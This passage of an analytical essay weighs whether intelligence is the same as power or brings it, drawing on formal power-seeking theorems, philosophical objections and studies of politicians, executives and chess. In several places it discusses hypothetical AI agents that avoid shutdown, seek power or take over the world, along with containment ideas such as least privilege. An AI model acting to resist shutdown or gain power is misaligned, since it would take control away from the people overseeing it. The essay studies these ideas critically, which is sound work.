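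"Tends to" refers to a count of possible goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of three states, and it cares almost entirely about where it ends up. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states, one to each, in 24 ways. The agent shuts down in the 6 arrangements where shutdown has the highest reward and avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 99 states in the room, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of the arrangements.

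Turner later extended the results to many agents that don't act perfectly, as long as someone could redirect them to other goals by changing their settings. He proved that in a range of situations most reward functions favour staying active and keeping options open. He also predicts, but has not proved, that most possible goals would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world.

The theorems count against the claim that keeping options open is the same as being intelligent, because every agent in the original model acts perfectly. The agents that shut down, in 6 of the 24 arrangements, are as competent as the ones that enter the room and differ from them only in their goals.

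### Thorstad's and Gallow's objections

The theorems support the seeking claim only if the count of possible goals is evidence about the goals that agents actually have. Thorstad doubts that it is. In one example, he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values the first outcome at 1 and the others at −100, −150 and −500. Three-quarters of the ways to assign these values to the four outcomes would make a crime the best choice. It doesn't follow that Thorstad had a three-in-four chance of growing up to be a criminal, or that he was lucky not to, because his upbringing and his ability to learn made some values far more likely than others.

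He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states in which the agent counts sheep, and the room still has three states, the highest of the 13 rewards is in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would enter Dreamland, and designers could avoid the danger by building one.

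Turner's defenders could answer that a sophisticated agent would recognize the ten states as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathizes with this answer but points out that it undermines the original argument, which also relied on counting states regardless of what they were like. This objection is a good one, and it resembles the problem with using anonymity to compare sets of jobs.

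Thorstad's third complaint is that the theorems don't establish the conclusion that worries people. An agent with power in Turner's sense is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and those goals could be harmless ones, such as saving the whales.

Turner and Thorstad disagree most about how closely training controls an agent's goals. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system could learn enough about morality, even from imperfect training, to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. In reply to a similar suggestion, Turner says that an AI may know what people want and still not do it. The theorems can't settle this, because the model doesn't include training. They do show that someone who expects a system to accept shutdown needs a reason to think its goals are of the less common kind.

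In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that agents may be biased towards keeping options open. As Thorstad reports, Gallow denies that this makes them dangerous. Disempowering people might remove options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also favour keeping options open without being willing to do whatever it takes to keep them open. Gallow adds that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, everyone has a use for it.

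### When agents agree about power

Tarsney tries to show what is true in instrumental convergence without relying on Turner's model. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and have random goals, meaning that every outcome is equally likely to be the one they want. He represents a position as a set of lotteries the agent can choose from, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome.

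Suppose position A offers every lottery that position B offers, plus some others. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely to choose A. If A extends B's set of lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose A and would accept some small risk to get there. Real choices are seldom like this, because most open some possibilities and close others.

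Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. His proof uses two positions, illustrated here with four outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two kinds of agent.

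| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't predict which position a random agent would choose without knowing which kind is more common. This is a problem for defining intelligence as maximising power, because two equally rational agents may disagree about which position has more power.

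Every such agent would like absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, at least as much as any other position, and would find near-absolute power nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a real chance of that much power. He thinks it is much less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and often means giving up a quiet private life.

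One person can gain power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing any. He describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes a source of conflict when people want different things and won't give way.

### What people do with options

Two experiments suggest that people seek options even when nobody has told them to. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the choices of 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2, in which players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. Players tried combinations that seemed likely to work, but they also favoured objects that looked useful for making further objects.

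This preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable meanings. People know that water has many uses, but they can't know that about an arbitrary symbol. So seeking options well depends on knowledge of the world, as most skills do. The game doesn't fully separate a liking for options from a wish to do well, because its goal is to make new objects. The study also didn't test whether more intelligent players sought options more.

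Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, studied people who kept options they had little use for. Players had a limited number of clicks, which they could use to open doors on a screen or to earn small sums in the room behind a door. In one version, a door shrank while a player ignored it and eventually disappeared. Players spent clicks and money to stop doors from disappearing, even when they had little interest in the rooms behind them. They still did this when they had more experience of the game and when they knew more about what the rooms paid.

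The last of the four experiments gave some initial evidence that the players disliked losing a door more than they valued flexibility. If keeping options open were the same as being intelligent, the players who ran back and forth to save worthless doors would have shown more intelligence than a player who found the best room and stayed there.

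## The argument that intelligence is not power, and the replies

Legg and Hutter's definition gives an agent credit for achieving goals, so an agent that only collects options earns none. Some critics think the definition still confuses how intelligent an agent is with the position it holds. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, which is nearly Legg and Hutter's wording. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin.

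### From a definition to Stalin

Patel came to think that the question was a good one. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains.
2. The most powerful rulers have more of this ability than anyone else.
3. So the most powerful rulers are the most intelligent people, and Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.
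4. That is absurd.
5. So the definition is wrong, because what it describes is power.

Patel grants that such rulers are very competent and clever. But people who talk about superintelligence aren't imagining Trump, only more so.

The second step is the doubtful one. A dictator can get a canal dug, a symphony written and a rival shot, but he does it by giving orders, and it isn't clear that the ability is *his*. In 1915 Nicholas II ruled Russia and Stalin was an exile in a Siberian village. If ability includes position, the tsar was far more intelligent than Stalin, and became much less intelligent when he lost his throne in 1917. If ability excludes position, the second step has no support, because nobody knows how well Stalin would have done as a village shopkeeper. So the argument shows that the definition is ambiguous, and that it is absurd if ability includes position.

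Patel also considers defining intelligence more narrowly, as skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but the most powerful people clearly aren't the most intelligent in this sense. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes. He suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height, though he gives no figures.

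### Authority, trust and cooperation

Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because he has the authority of the American government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy (a board game about alliances and war) mislead people about this, because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning.

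He thinks intelligence does more for groups than for the individuals who have it. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire. If he is right, intelligence can bring power to a country without bringing it to the country's inventors.

Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, since a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he argues that developers are making AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at those tasks isn't strongly correlated with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the normal capitalist way, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

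A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Patel relied too much on human examples. A physicist may know what could be built but have no idea how to get people to build it, while a ruler has the authority but little sense of what he could do with it. One AI system might have both kinds of understanding, and thousands of copies of it might pursue the same goals. This is a fair objection to reasoning from physicists to machines. The reader adds that such systems would still need someone to give them the opportunity, which is roughly what Patel means by authority.

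### Power as the ability to change one's surroundings

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replace the concept of intelligence with two others, capability and power. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and argue that AI's effects depend on power rather than intelligence.

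Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a comparison between modern people and their distant ancestors. The two groups differ little in biology, but modern people have the knowledge, tools and technology to alter the whole planet. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human power comes from technology. They say that in a sense we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

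One of their examples of this power, humans' ability to alter the climate, is an odd choice, because hardly anyone set out to warm the planet and governments have found it hard to stop the warming. If power is the ability to modify one's environment, side effects count towards it, and a volcano is powerful. The ability to bring about a chosen outcome is closer to what people fear an AI might have.

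In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, more capability may give AI systems more power, which may lead to people losing control of them. They expect capability to keep increasing indefinitely. They say that people who fear superintelligence doubt anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, and so try to make sure that a powerful system would share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power. One method is the security principle of "least privilege", which gives each system only the access it needs for its task. A system could then become more capable without becoming more powerful. This works only if the system can't use its capability to gain power, so distinguishing intelligence from power doesn't show that the plan is safe.

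They also say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. That is nearly true by definition, because a person with a machine can always do what the machine recommends. They acknowledge that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than follow the machine's recommendations. Such a person keeps the authority to decide but relies on the machine to work out what to do, and would find it hard to tell when its advice was bad.

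### Chimpanzees, elephants and mice

The writer David Chapman argues this from history in his web book *Better without AI*. People who warn about AI often say that humans are more powerful than chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, so a mind far more intelligent than ours would be unimaginably more powerful than us. Chapman answers that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says that technologies that made a real difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because cultures evolved, and that better brains almost certainly didn't cause the industrial revolution.

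The long delay is good evidence that intelligence isn't enough for power, but much weaker evidence that it isn't necessary, since chimpanzees had just as long and never gained the power that humans did. Chapman also understates the power of early humans, who used fire and had spread over most of the world before anyone farmed.

Ernest Davis, who had criticized Wissner-Gross's theory with Gary Marcus, later raised a similar doubt about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Davis rejects the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also expects the gap between a supercomputer and a person to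 be like the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

Davis also doubts that any machine could outsmart eight billion people who objected to being enslaved. He is not impressed by speed either, because if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do all the same things given ten times as long.

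The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that saving time can be a decisive advantage. Scientists who thought a million times faster than people could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. MIRI concedes that if a discovery required a giant particle accelerator, the fast thinkers might have to wait for somebody to build one. MIRI also argues that someone who travelled back a thousand years with all of today's knowledge and technology could conceivably come to dominate that world. This example suits the critics better, because the traveller has an ordinary brain but a better position than the locals.

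MIRI uses "intelligence" to mean power that doesn't come from an agent's bodily strength or its surroundings. It adds that this definition makes the link between intelligence and power trivial. This weakens the last step of Patel's argument, the claim that any definition of intelligence that includes power is mistaken. Power that an agent carries from one environment to the next is much closer to what people normally mean by "intelligence" than command of an army is.

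### The case that power comes from minds

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Power of Intelligence*, argues that people who underrate intelligence picture "booksmarts", such as a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, when the standard example should be any human being. Our ancestors had no claws, armour or venom, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree, yet their descendants cured smallpox and walked on the moon.

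Yudkowsky therefore finds several common remarks strange. People say that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". They say that intelligence is no match for a gun, although people used their intelligence to invent guns. They ask where an AI would get money, although people invented money too.

All of this is true of the species, but less true of its individual members. Most gun owners had no part in inventing guns, and an unintelligent person with a gun can rob someone who knows how to make one.

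Much of the dispute is about which comparison to make. Ancient and modern people have similar brains but different technology, so comparing them makes technology look decisive. Humans and chimpanzees began with much the same surroundings but different brains, so comparing them makes brains look decisive. Neither comparison helps much with an AI system that might have both a better mind and better tools than ours.

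Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the subject in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that nerds don't run the world, but say the difference between nerds and jocks is irrelevant because by "intelligence" they mean what separates humans from mice.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* defines intelligence by the work it does, much as one might define an engine as anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion. It divides this work into *prediction*, which is anticipating what will happen, and *steering*, which is choosing actions that lead to one result rather than another.

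Prediction has a nearly objective standard. A forecaster scores the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. If rain really has an 80% chance and she says 80%, her average score is

$$0.8 \log_2 0.8 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2 = -0.72$$

If she exaggerates and says 99%, her average score falls to −1.34. No other forecast beats the honest one, so good predictors with the same information tend to agree. Steering also needs a goal, and good steerers can have different goals. If Alice likes pepperoni and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob.

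An agent's position can affect both how well it predicts and how well it steers. A ruler with spies may predict a coup better than a brighter person who reads the newspapers, and he can steer a country by signing an order. Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of steering, the chess program Stockfish, avoids this problem because both players in a chess game start with the same pieces. Outside games, we still have to work out how much of an agent's steering comes from its mind and how much from its position.

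*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* grants that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power, because capabilities can run into bottlenecks. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* applies the word to capabilities rather than to the processes behind them, because a machine that did research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have an enormous impact whatever anyone called it. That is a sensible reason, but if "intelligent" means good at steering the world, then "intelligent machines would be powerful" is partly true by definition.

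### The same start for every agent

Legg and Hutter's formula is less ambiguous than their one-sentence summary because it evaluates every policy in the same environments, and a ruler's army exists in only one of those environments.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Two people, one more skilled than the other, could each be a ruler or a clerk. The table shows how many of the same ten goals each person would achieve in each role.

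| | As ruler | As clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled person | 9 | 3 |
| Unskilled person | 6 | 1 |

If the unskilled person is the ruler and the skilled one is the clerk, ranking them by raw success puts the unskilled person ahead, 6 to 3, which is Patel's absurd result. If each person's success is averaged over both jobs, the skilled person scores 6 and the unskilled person 3.5, whichever of them actually rules. So Patel's objection works against the sentence but not against the formula.

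The formula is hard to apply to real people, though, because nobody can put a clerk on the throne to measure what he would achieve there. A ruler's position also affects his policy, because a prince with good tutors learns things that a clerk's son never hears about, and takes that knowledge into every environment. The result also depends on how much weight each environment gets. Someone who would achieve 8 goals as ruler and 4 as clerk averages 6, the same as the skilled person, only if the two jobs count equally.

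Whether skill matters more to the ruler or the clerk depends on how we compare the figures in the table. Skill adds 3 goals for the ruler and 2 for the clerk, so it matters more to the ruler if we subtract. If we divide, it matters more to the clerk, because it multiplies the clerk's success by 3 and the ruler's by 1.5. Anyone who claims to have "controlled for position" has chosen one of these comparisons, perhaps without noticing.

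Whether to subtract or divide depends on the purpose. Someone who has to fill both jobs should subtract, because a skilled ruler and an unskilled clerk achieve 10 goals between them, while an unskilled ruler and a skilled clerk achieve 9. Someone trying to judge people's skill from their results might do better to divide, if luck tends to multiply success rather than add to it.

### Dividing by resources

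Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser define intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, which is another way to remove the effect of a person's position. Stalin could draw on the labour of a whole country, so his successes would count for much less. But this method requires someone to decide how much a ruler's position is worth. The next table divides each person's goals by the value of their position, counting the clerk's as 1 and trying two values for the ruler's.

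| Person | Goals | Score if ruling counts as 3 | Score if ruling counts as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled ruler | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Unskilled ruler | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Skilled clerk | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unskilled clerk | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No single value for ruling gives equal scores to both the two skilled people and the two unskilled people, as it should, because ruling triples what a skilled person achieves and multiplies what an unskilled person achieves by six. If ruling counts as 3, the skilled people tie, but the unskilled ruler scores twice as much as the unskilled clerk. If it counts as 6, the unskilled people tie, but the skilled clerk scores twice as much as the skilled ruler.

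Authority is also an odd thing to divide by, because exercising it doesn't use it up the way spending uses up money. A ruler whose subjects obey an order today can give another tomorrow, and they may obey it more readily. Division works much better for the two burglars at the safe, because they were doing the same task and anyone could count their tries.

### Social skill and office

When Patel contrasts rulers with physicists, he is comparing power with abstract reasoning and leaving out social skill. Yudkowsky would count social skill as intelligence, and so would Gardner, whose several kinds of intelligence include personal ones. They have a good case, because a politician who senses what a crowd wants and knows which ally is about to desert her is using her mind, and it would be arbitrary to call only abstract reasoning intelligent. Rulers would probably look more intelligent by this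 broader standard than by Patel's.

Social skill wouldn't account for all their power, however. When an American president loses an election, the armed forces stop taking his orders at noon on Inauguration Day. He is just as charming and cunning a minute later, so he has lost something other than social skill. Even charm depends partly on the audience, since an accent that people trust in one town may put people off in the next.

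Another risk is making the concept of intelligence too broad. Ambition, patience and a willingness to be cruel help people gain power, and they are in the brain as much as charisma is. Anyone who counts all such traits as intelligence will find that intelligence brings power, but only because they have defined intelligence as whatever brings power.

### Authority that somebody had to win

Stalin is an awkward example for Patel because he rose from exile to lead the Soviet Union partly by outmanoeuvring his rivals, so his authority is some evidence of his ability. Nicholas II, who inherited his throne, would have suited the argument better. Luck also played a part in Stalin's rise, since without a war and a revolution he might have stayed in Siberia. Historians write far more about the exile who became a dictator than about exiles of equal ability who didn't.

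If intelligence did win Stalin his authority, then it was a cause of his power, and a cause is different from its effect. This would be evidence that intelligence tends to bring power, but it would count against the claim that they are the same. Patel could accept it and still distinguish intelligence from power.

He could also point out that other people have to grant authority, and they may prefer a leader they trust to a cleverer one they don't. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on something similar when they propose to limit what capable AI systems can reach. Their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is largely about how much power a very capable mind could gain among people determined not to give it authority. They could agree on every definition and still disagree about that.

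## Evidence on whether intelligence brings power

The claim that intelligence tends to bring power can be checked in people, because armies and schools have given intelligence tests to millions of young people and researchers can find out what became of them. The tests don't score wealth or office, so a link between scores and power would be a finding, not true by definition. Power is harder to measure. Researchers use income, rank and office as stand-ins, but none of these is very good. For example, a dentist may have a high income but little influence outside dentistry.

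### Test scores and later success

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) combined the results of longitudinal studies, in which people took an intelligence test and researchers recorded their education, occupation and income later. Intelligence had a correlation of 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupation and 0.20 with income, each based on more than 58,000 people.

A correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and income is small. People with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, have incomes only a fifth of a standard deviation above average, on average, and intelligence accounts for about 4% of the variance in income. Parents' income predicts a person's income equally well, and being male predicts it almost as well (0.18).

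Strenze's later dissertation of the same title (2015) presents these results alongside other meta-analyses. Some of the outcomes are closer to power over people than income is.

| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Supervisor's rating of job performance | 0.53 |
| Productivity of the group a person leads | 0.33 |
| Promotions at work | 0.28 |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 |
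| Peers' rating of a leader | 0.17 |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 |

Intelligence seems to help more with doing the work than with winning people over. A leader's intelligence correlates about twice as strongly with the group's output as with peers' opinions of the leader. This fits Patel's view that power depends on authority and trust that other people have to give. However, the figures come from different sets of studies, so small differences between them mean little.

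A correlation also doesn't show that intelligence causes success. Strenze distinguishes three explanations for the correlation. Intelligent people may succeed because they are better at solving the problems they face, a good home may raise both test scores and success, or schools and employers may use test scores to decide whom to admit or hire. In the third case, a high score helps people succeed regardless of what the test measures.

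The second explanation can't be complete, because intelligence still predicts success among people whose parents had similar education, jobs and incomes. Family background also still matters among people of similar intelligence. The third is harder to rule out, since American colleges use admission tests that correlate strongly with IQ tests. To the extent that it is right, clever people owe some of their success to institutions that chose to reward cleverness and could reward something else instead.

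### Politicians and their brothers

Political office is a better stand-in for power than income is. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked Swedish election records to the tests that the army gave to nearly all men at 18 or 19. On the cognitive test, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above. On an IQ scale, those averages would be about 110 and 113. Average scores rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament.

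In Sweden, ability does seem to help people into office, and family connections alone don't seem to explain this result. Well-connected families might also tend to have clever sons, but their connections should help a politician's siblings too. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the gap in scores between elected politicians and their own siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population. The fathers of local councillors also had almost the same distribution of earnings as other men.

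However, the most able people are mostly elsewhere. The table gives average 2011 scores on the army's nine-point scales, where the average man scores a little over 5.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Local councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
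| University economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The leadership score comes from an interview in which a psychologist judges qualities such as persistence, initiative and emotional stability. Members of parliament do better on it than university economists, who beat them on the cognitive test. (The army gave this interview only to men who scored at least 5 on the cognitive test, so the leadership averages leave out the rest.)

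Sweden is a rich, stable democracy in which parties decide the order of candidates on the ballot. The results are weak evidence of how people gain power in a dictatorship, where skill at detecting plots may matter more than pattern recognition.

### Chief executives and height

In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same army tests to study about 26,000 men who later ran Swedish companies. The median head of a large company had higher cognitive ability than 83% of men, was taller than 74%, and outscored 92% on the psychologist's interview, which Adams and colleagues treat as a measure of noncognitive ability.

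For chief executives, intelligence matters more than height, contrary to Patel's suspicion that extreme power correlates more with height. When Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of running a company, cognitive ability accounted for 31% of the weight and height for 12%. An extra centimetre of height helped about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Patel is right that something else matters more than intelligence, because noncognitive ability accounted for 58%.

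Running a company isn't extreme power in Patel's sense, and nobody has given presidents and dictators the same test. But the comparison with height was a guess, and the nearest available evidence suggests the opposite.

High scores on the three traits were far from enough to make someone head of a large company. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the traits than the median large-company head. About 18,000 of them worked as managers, so most of these managers were on a career path that could have led to the top job. They outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than 100 to one. The traits also explained little of the pay gap. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as other workers, and still earned 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the traits.

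Chief executives who had founded a family company or inherited its management scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than those of companies outside family control. The heirs' lower scores are easy to explain, since the family chooses from few candidates. But founders scored hardly any higher than heirs, even though many had built up their companies themselves. Adams and colleagues suggest that connections, early business experience and luck may all play a part.

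### The most powerful person in a million

People who point out that rulers aren't geniuses usually take this as evidence that intelligence does little to bring power. It is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose intelligence and power correlate at $r$ and are *jointly normal*, which means that each follows a bell curve and that average intelligence rises in a straight line with power. Someone who is $p$ standard deviations above average in power then has an expected intelligence of

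$$r \times p$$

standard deviations above average. The most powerful of a million people is expected to be about 4.86 standard deviations above average in power. If the correlation is 0.3, their expected intelligence is 0.3 × 4.86, or about 1.5 standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 122. Roughly 72,000 people in the million have a higher IQ than that.

| Correlation | Expected IQ of the most powerful person | People in the million with a higher IQ |
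|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 107 | 313,000 |
| 0.2 | 115 | 165,000 |
| 0.3 | 122 | 72,000 |
| 0.5 | 136 | 7,500 |
| 0.7 | 151 | 330 |
| 1.0 | 173 | 0 |

Even if the correlation between intelligence and power were 0.7, much higher than the ones Strenze reports, the most powerful person in the million would typically be less intelligent than hundreds of the others. If the correlation is 0.3, the most intelligent person in the million is expected to be only 1.5 standard deviations above average in power, which would make them comfortable and fairly obscure.

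Intelligence still makes a large difference to a person's chances of becoming powerful. With the same correlation of 0.3, someone with an IQ of 100 has about 1 chance in 1,700 of being among the thousand most powerful people in the million. Someone with an IQ of 145 has about 1 chance in 92, or 18 times the chance. But only about 1,350 people in the million have an IQ above 145, so they fill about 19 of the thousand places. So the physicists could fail to run the world even if their intelligence helped them a great deal.

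The Swedish data suggest that 0.3 is a reasonable guess. Sweden has 349 members of parliament and had about 7 million adults during the period Dal Bó and colleagues studied. If the members were the 349 most powerful adults, they would average about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean in power. Their average cognitive score of 0.84 would then imply a correlation of 0.84/4.1, or about 0.2. The same calculation for the heads of large companies gives about 0.24. But many people outside parliament have more power than a backbencher, so members are less exceptional in power than assumed here, and the true correlation is probably somewhat higher.

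### Whether the link weakens at the top

The straight-line assumption matters most at the extremes, where evidence is scarce and researchers disagree. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their army test scores. Ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

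According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between top occupations such as doctor, judge, accountant and member of parliament were similarly unrelated to differences in cognitive ability. Luck and the social environment a person was born into probably play a major role in the highest wages, according to an announcement from the University of Amsterdam (2023).

Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish army tests and found that the link between ability and earnings grew stronger towards the top, with no levelling off. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile of cognitive ability, those at the 90th were at the 68th, and those in the top 1% were at the 80th.

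Terviö calls the difference between the two countries a mystery. His paper is a first draft, and his data replace every wage in the top 1% with the group's median, so he can't say what happens among the very highest earners. He also counts income from people's own businesses, while the Swedish analysis uses wages. Whichever result is right, most top earners in both countries aren't geniuses. Even in Finland, where the link is stronger, only about 29% of the top 1% have the highest score on the nine-point scale.

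High intelligence might also become a handicap for leaders. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) studied 379 middle managers and found that colleagues' ratings of their leadership rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, then fell. This may be because followers struggle to understand, or identify with, a leader much more intelligent than they are. The peak is close to the IQ of 122 in the calculation above only by coincidence, since that calculation assumes that more intelligence always helps. The ratings also measure how a leader comes across, and a manager whose staff find her hard to understand may still control their budget.

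### Countries and their averages

Patel's view that intelligence does more for groups than for their members draws on the economist Garett Jones. Jones argues that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, but a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. He attributes this to the benefits intelligence has for other people. In a cleverer society, he says, people save more, cooperate more, and can organise projects as complicated as making semiconductors.

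The stronger correlation doesn't by itself support that explanation, because averaging removes luck. Suppose nobody's intelligence benefits anyone else, and each person's income depends a little on intelligence and mostly on luck. The correlation among individuals would then be low. But in a country of a million people, good and bad luck would nearly cancel out, so even small differences in average intelligence between countries would correlate almost perfectly with differences in average income. To show that intelligence benefits other people, Jones needs evidence that an extra IQ point goes with a larger gain in income between countries than between individuals in the same country.

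The data are also poor. Many of the national averages come from collections by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. Critics object that the two relied on small or unrepresentative samples for many poor countries and filled gaps with estimates from neighbouring countries. International school tests have better samples, but they measure schooling as well as ability.

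Cause and effect may run in both directions, and a country may have high scores because it is rich. Richer countries have better schools and healthier children, and average scores on reasoning tests have risen far too quickly for genetic change to explain. Jones's idea is plausible, since a semiconductor plant needs many capable people in one place, but the national correlations are weak evidence for it.

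### Power that people copied from one another

Another argument about groups gives the individual mind an even smaller role. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their power mainly to *cultural learning*, the ability to copy what others know. One person discovers a slightly better way to make a canoe, others copy it, and someone in the next generation improves it again. After enough rounds, people use methods that none of them could have invented and many can't explain.

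Henrich supports this with cases of explorers who got into trouble in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills were stranded at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern whose seed-like spores need careful preparation. Burke and Wills ate large amounts of nardoo without preparing it the local way, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over many generations, but there is no reason to think the two men had worse brains.

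This explains how human power could grow enormously over a few thousand years while brains stayed much the same. It shows that a good mind can do very little without inherited knowledge. But copying well is a mental ability too, and other apes are much worse at it than people. The argument also leaves open that a better mind would gain a lot today. An improvement in the mind could matter far more in a modern library than it would have at Cooper Creek, because the mind would have more knowledge to work with.

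### Chess with a piece missing

None of this evidence cleanly separates ability from position, because able people tend to gain better positions. Chess allows a cleaner test because one player can start with fewer pieces, which worsens her position by a known amount without changing her skill.

For years, chess programs have been far stronger than any human when both sides start with the same pieces. In January 2016 the program Komodo played a four-game match against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, and gave him a different small advantage in each game, such as an extra pawn. Komodo won one game and drew three. In 2020 it played the grandmaster David Smerdon, starting each game without one of its knights, and lost the match 5–1.

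So a knight was enough to outweigh a very large difference in skill, until programmers trained versions of another program, Leela, specifically to play with a piece missing. These versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games at knight odds. An ordinary program chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so when it is a knight down it gives every move a low chance of success. The specially trained versions choose complicated positions in which a human is likely to go wrong. How large a handicap skill can overcome therefore depends partly on how well the stronger player understands the weaker one.

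It is hard to say how much of this applies outside chess. The stronger mind has an easier task in chess because the rules never change, nothing is hidden and the pieces always move as directed. A clever adviser with no authority can't count on any of that. But a material disadvantage is harder to overcome in chess, because a player can't acquire new pieces except by promoting a pawn. Outside chess, someone who starts with little can earn money, make allies or invent a weapon. Chess gives good evidence that a much better mind can lose if its disadvantage is large enough, but we can't use it to work out how much intelligence would offset a larger army.

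### Two predictions about AI

Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep capable AI systems from gaining power. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that there are few real-world tasks in which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They argue that in many other tasks, people already perform close to the best possible level, and most of the remaining error comes from chance.

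For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that the predictions are somewhat imprecise, because they don't say how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or consistently overconfident forecasts.

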